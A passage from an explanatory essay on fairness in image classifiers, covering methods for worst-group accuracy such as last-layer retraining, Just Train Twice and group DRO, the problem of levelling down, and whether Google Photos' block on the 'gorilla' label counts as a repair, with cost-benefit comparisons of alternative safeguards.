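1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Keep every layer except the last one.
3. Take a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group.
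4. Train a new last layer on that set, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore unhelpful features.

With the new last layer, worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. This is about as good as group DRO and needs far less computing, but the comparison is not quite equal because the new layer was trained on group-labelled pictures that group DRO used only for choosing settings.

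The method works on Waterbirds because the network already has the features it needs. During its Waterbirds training, one network saw only birds against matching backgrounds, so it saw no waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test pictures but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. However, its earlier training on ImageNet may have supplied what the Waterbirds pictures lacked.

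In a test without that head start, the top half of each picture showed a simple digit and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise, such as a car or a truck. The network was supposed to learn the bottom half, but in training it could use the digit as a shortcut to the label. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the network's worst-group accuracy was zero. Retraining the last layer recovered the right feature when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it showed a car or a truck. When 1% of the training pictures broke the pattern, the method worked well for all three types of image, so a few exceptions can be enough for a network to learn a feature it would otherwise ignore.

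Results on medical data are less encouraging. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that the method could improve accuracy on the group the model classified least accurately, but that the model could still rely on shortcuts.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

Labelling every training picture by group is expensive, and data protection law may restrict labelling by race. In *Just Train Twice* (2021), Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues proposed using a network's own errors to find the rare cases. The developer trains a first network briefly, lists the training pictures it gets wrong, and trains a second network on the same set with those pictures repeated many times.

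This works when the first network relies on the shortcut. In Waterbirds, that network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of its errors but only 1.2% of the training set. The second network's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA.

But the method still needed some group labels. Liu and colleagues used labelled validation pictures (pictures set aside for choosing settings) to decide how long to train and how many times to repeat the misclassified pictures. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation pictures worked as well as the full set, but halving that number lowered worst-group accuracy to 76.0%.

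A developer may also label the wrong groups, because the traits people label may not be the shortcuts a model uses, as Li, Liu and colleagues point out in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026). Their method looks for unusual examples in the features of several networks, since a shortcut that is hard to see in one network's features may be clearer in another's. They report better worst-group accuracy on seven benchmarks of pictures, text, speech and medical images.

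### Careful tuning explains much of the gain

The specialised methods look less impressive in later comparisons. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation pictures. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets. Their main test used no group labels, so methods that normally balance groups could balance only the classes, such as "blond" and "not blond".

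Each cell in the table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, then CelebA. The early results for the first three methods come from Sagawa and colleagues, and those for the other two come from the papers that proposed them.

| Method | Early results | 2021 comparison | 2023 comparison, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7%, 47.8% | 85.5%, 79.7% | 69.1%, 57.6% |
| Reweighting | 88.0%, 83.3% | 87.6%, 84.3% | 71.9%, 69.6% |
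| Group DRO | 91.4%, 88.9% | 87.1%, 86.9% | 73.1%, 68.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7%, 81.1% | 85.6%, 75.6% | 71.2%, 48.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9%, 88.3% | not tested | 89.0%, 73.7% |

With careful tuning, ordinary training came within a few points of group DRO on Waterbirds. Subsampling the groups reached 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, and trained about seven times as fast as group DRO. These results suggest that developers should try simple balancing first. They also show that much of the value of group labels comes from using them to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

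Without group labels, a developer can still choose settings by the model's accuracy on its worst label, the one it classifies least accurately. This works better than choosing by average accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the model with the highest average accuracy had a worst-group accuracy 15 points below that of the best possible choice. For the model that did best on its worst label, the gap was only 1.8 points. This method probably works because the rare group often belongs to a rare label, as blond men do. It might not reveal a problem with dark-skinned people if they were equally rare under every label.

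Yang and colleagues found that existing methods consistently helped when the problem was a shortcut or a rare label. The methods helped little when a group was rare but not tied to a particular label, and not at all when the training set left a group out. A photo collection with few dark-skinned people is often closer to these last two cases than to Waterbirds. None of the photo datasets in the comparison sorted people by skin tone, so it is unknown how much the methods would help dark-skinned people.

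Better worst-group accuracy can also bring more false positives. Suppose 200 of 10,000 men are blond. One classifier finds 94 of them and wrongly labels 1% of the other men blond, so about half of its "blond" labels are correct. Another finds 176 but wrongly labels 8% of the other men blond, so only 18% of its "blond" labels are correct. The second classifier's worst-group accuracy is higher, at 88% compared with 47%, but most of the results in a search for blond men would be wrong. Yang and colleagues found a similar conflict on several datasets.

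### Levelling down

Some training methods try to equalize error rates across groups rather than lower the highest one. Suppose a detector finds 95% of pale faces and 85% of dark ones. Replacing it with one that finds 80% of each removes the gap but makes detection worse for both groups. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off.

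Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found the same pattern in real classifiers. They applied a range of existing fairness methods to CelebA and averaged the results over 13 labels. The methods narrowed the gap between men and women, but each one lowered accuracy for both sexes.

A training rule that requires equal error rates across groups is especially likely to fail with large networks, because they fit nearly all their training pictures. Their error rates on those pictures are already almost zero for every group, so the rule has nothing useful to correct. The gap between groups appears only on new pictures. A method can still narrow that gap by making the network less accurate overall, since even a classifier that gives everyone the same answer has no gap.

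*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) adds that many classifiers can satisfy the same equality rule. Developers usually pick the most accurate one, which often achieves equality by serving the better-off group less well.

Group DRO minimizes the largest loss among the groups, and making a better-off group worse does not lower that loss. The method can still reduce accuracy for the larger groups, but only as a side effect of helping the worst-off group.

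Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its worst group's error rate and gathering more data for that group. They also generated extra pictures of whichever group the model classified least accurately. When they grouped people by both sex and label, this raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered average accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. The gain in worst-group accuracy was only about a quarter of a percentage point when they grouped people by sex alone and used a smaller training set.

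### Do large pretrained models still need these methods?

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public vision-language models without training them on the task. Besides CelebA, they used UrbanCars, in which a model must tell city cars from country cars despite misleading cues from the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow.

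The best group of models, trained on a large filtered collection of web pictures called DFN-5B, had an average worst-group accuracy of 86.2% on CelebA, about as good as the specialised methods achieved with older networks. Results on UrbanCars were less predictable. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars, so a developer could learn almost nothing from their ImageNet scores about how they handle shortcuts.

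Making a model larger did not reliably help. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones averaged 2.6 points higher accuracy on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The effect on worst-group accuracy varied widely and was positive almost as often as negative.

Models trained on more data or better-filtered data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on both tests. On UrbanCars, models trained on a carefully filtered collection of roughly 2 billion pictures averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, but the averages cover different kinds of models, so other design choices may explain part of it. Filtering can also remove pictures from other cultures.

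Developers can improve these models without retraining them. *SAGE* (2025) chooses the wording of the labels to reduce the influence of shortcuts. With a small CLIP model on CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy to 77.5%, compared with about 70% for simpler ways of choosing or combining the wording.

Pretraining can also supply examples that a task's own training set lacks. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) presents a method that makes a CLIP model less sensitive to backgrounds. The model did almost equally well on Waterbirds whether 5% of the training birds had mismatched backgrounds or none did. The web pictures that CLIP models learn from probably include many waterbirds on land.

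## Was blocking the word "gorilla" a repair?

Blocking the word was not a repair, because it stopped Google Photos from showing the label without changing the classifier that had confused people with gorillas. Google says it has improved its technology since 2015, but users cannot check this while the app never shows the label. The block may still have been the right decision, because the harm from an insulting label far outweighs the benefit of a correct one.

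### From one word to most primates

Google's first fix in 2015 did not work well enough, so the company decided to stop giving any photo the "gorilla" tag, according to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015). This rule is an output filter, which withholds some of a model's answers without changing the model.

The block was still in place in January 2018, when Wired published a test of the app with more than 40,000 animal pictures. The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018) reports that the app found pandas, poodles and even baboons, gibbons and orangutans. But it returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", the four words Techdirt lists. Google confirmed that it had removed the terms because of the 2015 incident.

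Google Cloud Vision, the company's service for businesses, still recognised gorillas. MIT Technology Review's *Google Photos Still Has a Problem with Gorillas* (2018) took this as a sign that the block was a public relations move. There was also a practical reason to treat the two products differently, because Cloud Vision sends its labels to a developer, who can filter them before anyone else sees them, whereas Google Photos put labels on people's pictures. Cloud Vision's ability to recognise gorillas also does not show how often it mistook people for them.

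By May 2023 the block seems to have grown. The New York Times tested several photo apps with 44 images of people, animals and objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans, although the collection contained all of them. It did find lemurs, which are more distant relatives of humans. Forty-four images are too few to measure how well an app recognises any one animal, but Google's spokesman, Michael Marconi, confirmed that the company had blocked labels for monkeys and apes.

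The evidence about Apple is less direct. Its app also failed to find most primates, and a search for "gorilla" worked only when the word appeared in a picture, such as one of Gorilla Tape. The problem is at least as old as the blog post *Suggested searches in Apple Photos* (2019), which described a search for "gorilla" that found nothing in a library containing gorilla photos. Apple declined to comment, and it is unclear whether it blocked the label or never included it. Amazon's app did return gorillas, but mixed with other primates.

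### After Gemini arrived

Google has since rebuilt the search. Ask Photos, which uses the company's Gemini models to answer questions about a user's pictures, reached its first American users in September 2024 (Aspinall, 2024, *Improved search in Google Photos*). No published test of primate searches since then is known, so it is unclear whether the block remains. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, mentions complaints that Ask Photos often fails at simple tasks such as finding a monkey at the zoo. The block could be responsible, but users complained about other simple searches too.

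Google Photos still seems to block some words. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* described a Reddit user's complaint that searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" returned nothing, even in the classic search without Gemini. Searching for "hemp" brought up the pictures.

A missed synonym is only a nuisance in a search for cannabis, but it could be a serious gap in a filter against insults. The 2015 app chose from a fixed list of labels, so deleting a label stopped the app from using it. A model that writes its own descriptions could compare a person to an ape without using any of the four blocked words.

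### When is a label worth showing?

Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, defended the block by asking how often anyone needs to label a gorilla, compared with the harm of repeating a racist stereotype. Marconi likewise said that the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm." Their argument can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the label is right, B the good that a right label does, and H the harm that a wrong one does. Showing the label does more good than harm on average if

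p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + B).

If a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good, the app should show the label whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong label does 10,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, the app should show the label only when it is more than 99.99% likely to be right.

Nobody has measured the real ratio, but one wrong label can do a lot of harm. In his newsletter post *Commercially Encoded Perspectives, Communally Decoded Intent* (2025), Alciné writes that he had to hide his friend's identity for two years after the episode, and that he moved from New York to California. Much of this may have come from the publicity rather than the label itself, but a company that shows such labels risks causing both kinds of harm.

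The rule can be made less strict, because only some wrong labels are insulting. Calling a chimpanzee a gorilla does almost no harm. The app could therefore compare the probability that the photo shows a gorilla with the probability that it shows a person:

P(gorilla) × B > P(person) × H

With the same ratio of 10,000, a photo that is 90% likely to show a gorilla and almost 10% likely to show a chimpanzee qualifies if the probability of a person is below 0.009%.

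Google Photos receives more than 6 billion uploads a day, according to *Ask Photos* (Selier, 2024), so one error per billion photos would mean about six a day, or more than 2,000 a year. If one upload in 100,000 showed a gorilla, the app could correctly label 60,000 gorilla photos a day, but six insulting labels would cancel out all the benefit.

By the 3/n rule of thumb for audits, Google would need to test about 3 billion photos and find no errors to show that the error rate is below one in a billion. Engineers could test the classifier on difficult photos, such as dim pictures of dark-skinned people, but this would not tell them how often errors occur in ordinary use. The difficulty of measuring such a rare error is a good argument for the block, which prevents the label however often the classifier makes the mistake.

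### Scores must be accurate for every group

The rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, so that about one in 10,000 labels with a probability of 99.99% is wrong. Even if the probabilities are accurate on average, the model can be overconfident about a group that was rare in its training data, and the rule would then fail for that group.

Suppose an app shows a million "gorilla" labels with an average probability of 99.995%, and 50 of them are wrong, as the probabilities predict. All 50 are on photos of people. If each of these errors does 10,000 times as much harm as a right label does good, together they do as much harm as 500,000 right labels do good, so the labels do more good than harm overall. But suppose 50,000 of the labels, including 40 of the errors, are in Black users' photo libraries. The harm to those users equals the good done by 400,000 right labels, and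 they have only 49,960. The labels do them about eight times as much harm as good, while other users as a group benefit.

Developers can correct a group's probabilities by comparing them with the true answers on labelled photos. But at this level of confidence, the classifier makes only about one error in 10,000 photos, so the correction would need a very large number of photos from each group. The app would also need a way to choose which correction to use, which could mean sorting users by skin tone. A complete block doesn't use probabilities, so it protects every group equally from the blocked word.

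### What the block leaves in place

The main objection to the block is that it may leave the fault in the model. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, asked how people could trust the software in other situations. A classifier that confuses dark-skinned people with apes may make related mistakes that blocking four words does not prevent.

Google Vision, Google's service for businesses, made a mistake of this kind in 2021. Kayser-Bril reports that it gave the label "Mammals" to a picture of dark-skinned characters but not to a slightly altered version, although labels such as "Human Body" were similar for both. A search of Google's images suggested that the company used "Mammal" only for animals. Blocking "gorilla" would not have prevented this mistake. Blocking "mammal" and "animal" too would make the app much less useful, because people search for animals far more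 often than for gorillas.

The block also prevents users from telling whether Google has fixed the original error. Ordóñez speculated that Google and Apple might now be able to tell primates from people but did not want to risk another scandal. If the fault remains, users cannot report it because they never see the label. Alciné told The New York Times that he would never have faith in this kind of AI. In his 2025 post, he added that collecting enough data to pass a company's internal tests does not necessarily stop old assumptions from being repeated.

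This is more an objection to Google's secrecy than to the block. Google could keep the label hidden from users, run the classifier on photos of volunteers, and publish how often it labeled them gorillas, broken down by skin tone and lighting. The block could then protect users while engineers retrained the classifier.

### What the alternatives miss

Google could have used a less drastic safeguard, but each has its own weakness.

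A stricter confidence threshold when a person may be present would let Google Photos keep the label for clear pictures of gorillas. Zunger's 2015 plan to restrict certain words was probably similar. Rappler quotes him as saying that the words would depend on the language, so Google would need a separate list for each language. Google chose a stricter threshold for "gun" after the thermometer test in 2020. A stricter threshold doesn't prevent errors that the classifier makes with high confidence.

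A separate person detector could block the "gorilla" label whenever it found someone in the photo, as Google's first fix probably did with faces. This fails when the detector misses the person, and a dim photo can cause errors in both programs. Detecting the person also does not help if the software does not use the result. Apple's app, for example, gave one of AlgorithmWatch's pictures both the "People" and the "Animals" label. This approach would also hide the label where it is correct, as on photos of visitors beside a gorilla enclosure.

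Abstaining means giving no answer when the model's confidence is low. Like a stricter threshold, it doesn't prevent errors made with high confidence, and it can leave dark-skinned people with fewer useful labels if the model's confidence is lower for them. A model could use a broader label instead, but "animal" is still an insult when the picture shows a person. In the 2023 test, Google Lens, an app that searches the web using a photo, gave no name for a gorilla but displayed similar pictures, which showed other gorillas. If it matched a photo of a Black person to gorillas, those pictures could still be insulting.

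Human reviewers could check each "gorilla" label before a user saw it. At ten seconds a photo, checking 60,000 labels a day would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Privacy is the greater obstacle, because the reviewers would see strangers' personal pictures. Google promises in *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* that people do not review the feature's responses except when a user gives feedback or, in rare cases, to deal with abuse or harm. Review after feedback comes too late to prevent the insult. Reviewers who see hundreds of real gorillas for each mistake may also approve a wrong label out of habit.

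To compare these safeguards, suppose people upload 60,000 photos of gorillas and 3 billion photos of people each day, and the classifier mistakes a person for a gorilla in one of every 10 million photos of people. A stricter threshold hides half of the right labels and 95% of the wrong ones. A person detector hides a third of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones. Reviewers catch 99% of the wrong labels. A right label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −10,000. In the last column, the classifier makes the mistake only once in a billion photos of people.

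| Safeguard | Right labels a day | Wrong labels a day | Net good | Net good if errors are 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 300 | −2,940,000 | +30,000 |
| Stricter threshold | 30,000 | 15 | −120,000 | +28,500 |
| Person detector | 40,000 | 60 | −560,000 | +34,000 |
| Threshold and detector, if their errors are independent | 20,000 | 3 | −10,000 | +19,700 |
| Human review | 60,000 | 3 | +30,000 | +59,700 |
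| Complete block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The block is better than every other option except human review, which raises the privacy problem, if the error rate is the higher one, but it is the worst option in the table if the rate is the lower one. The case for keeping the block therefore depends on how often the current classifier still makes the mistake, which Google has not published.
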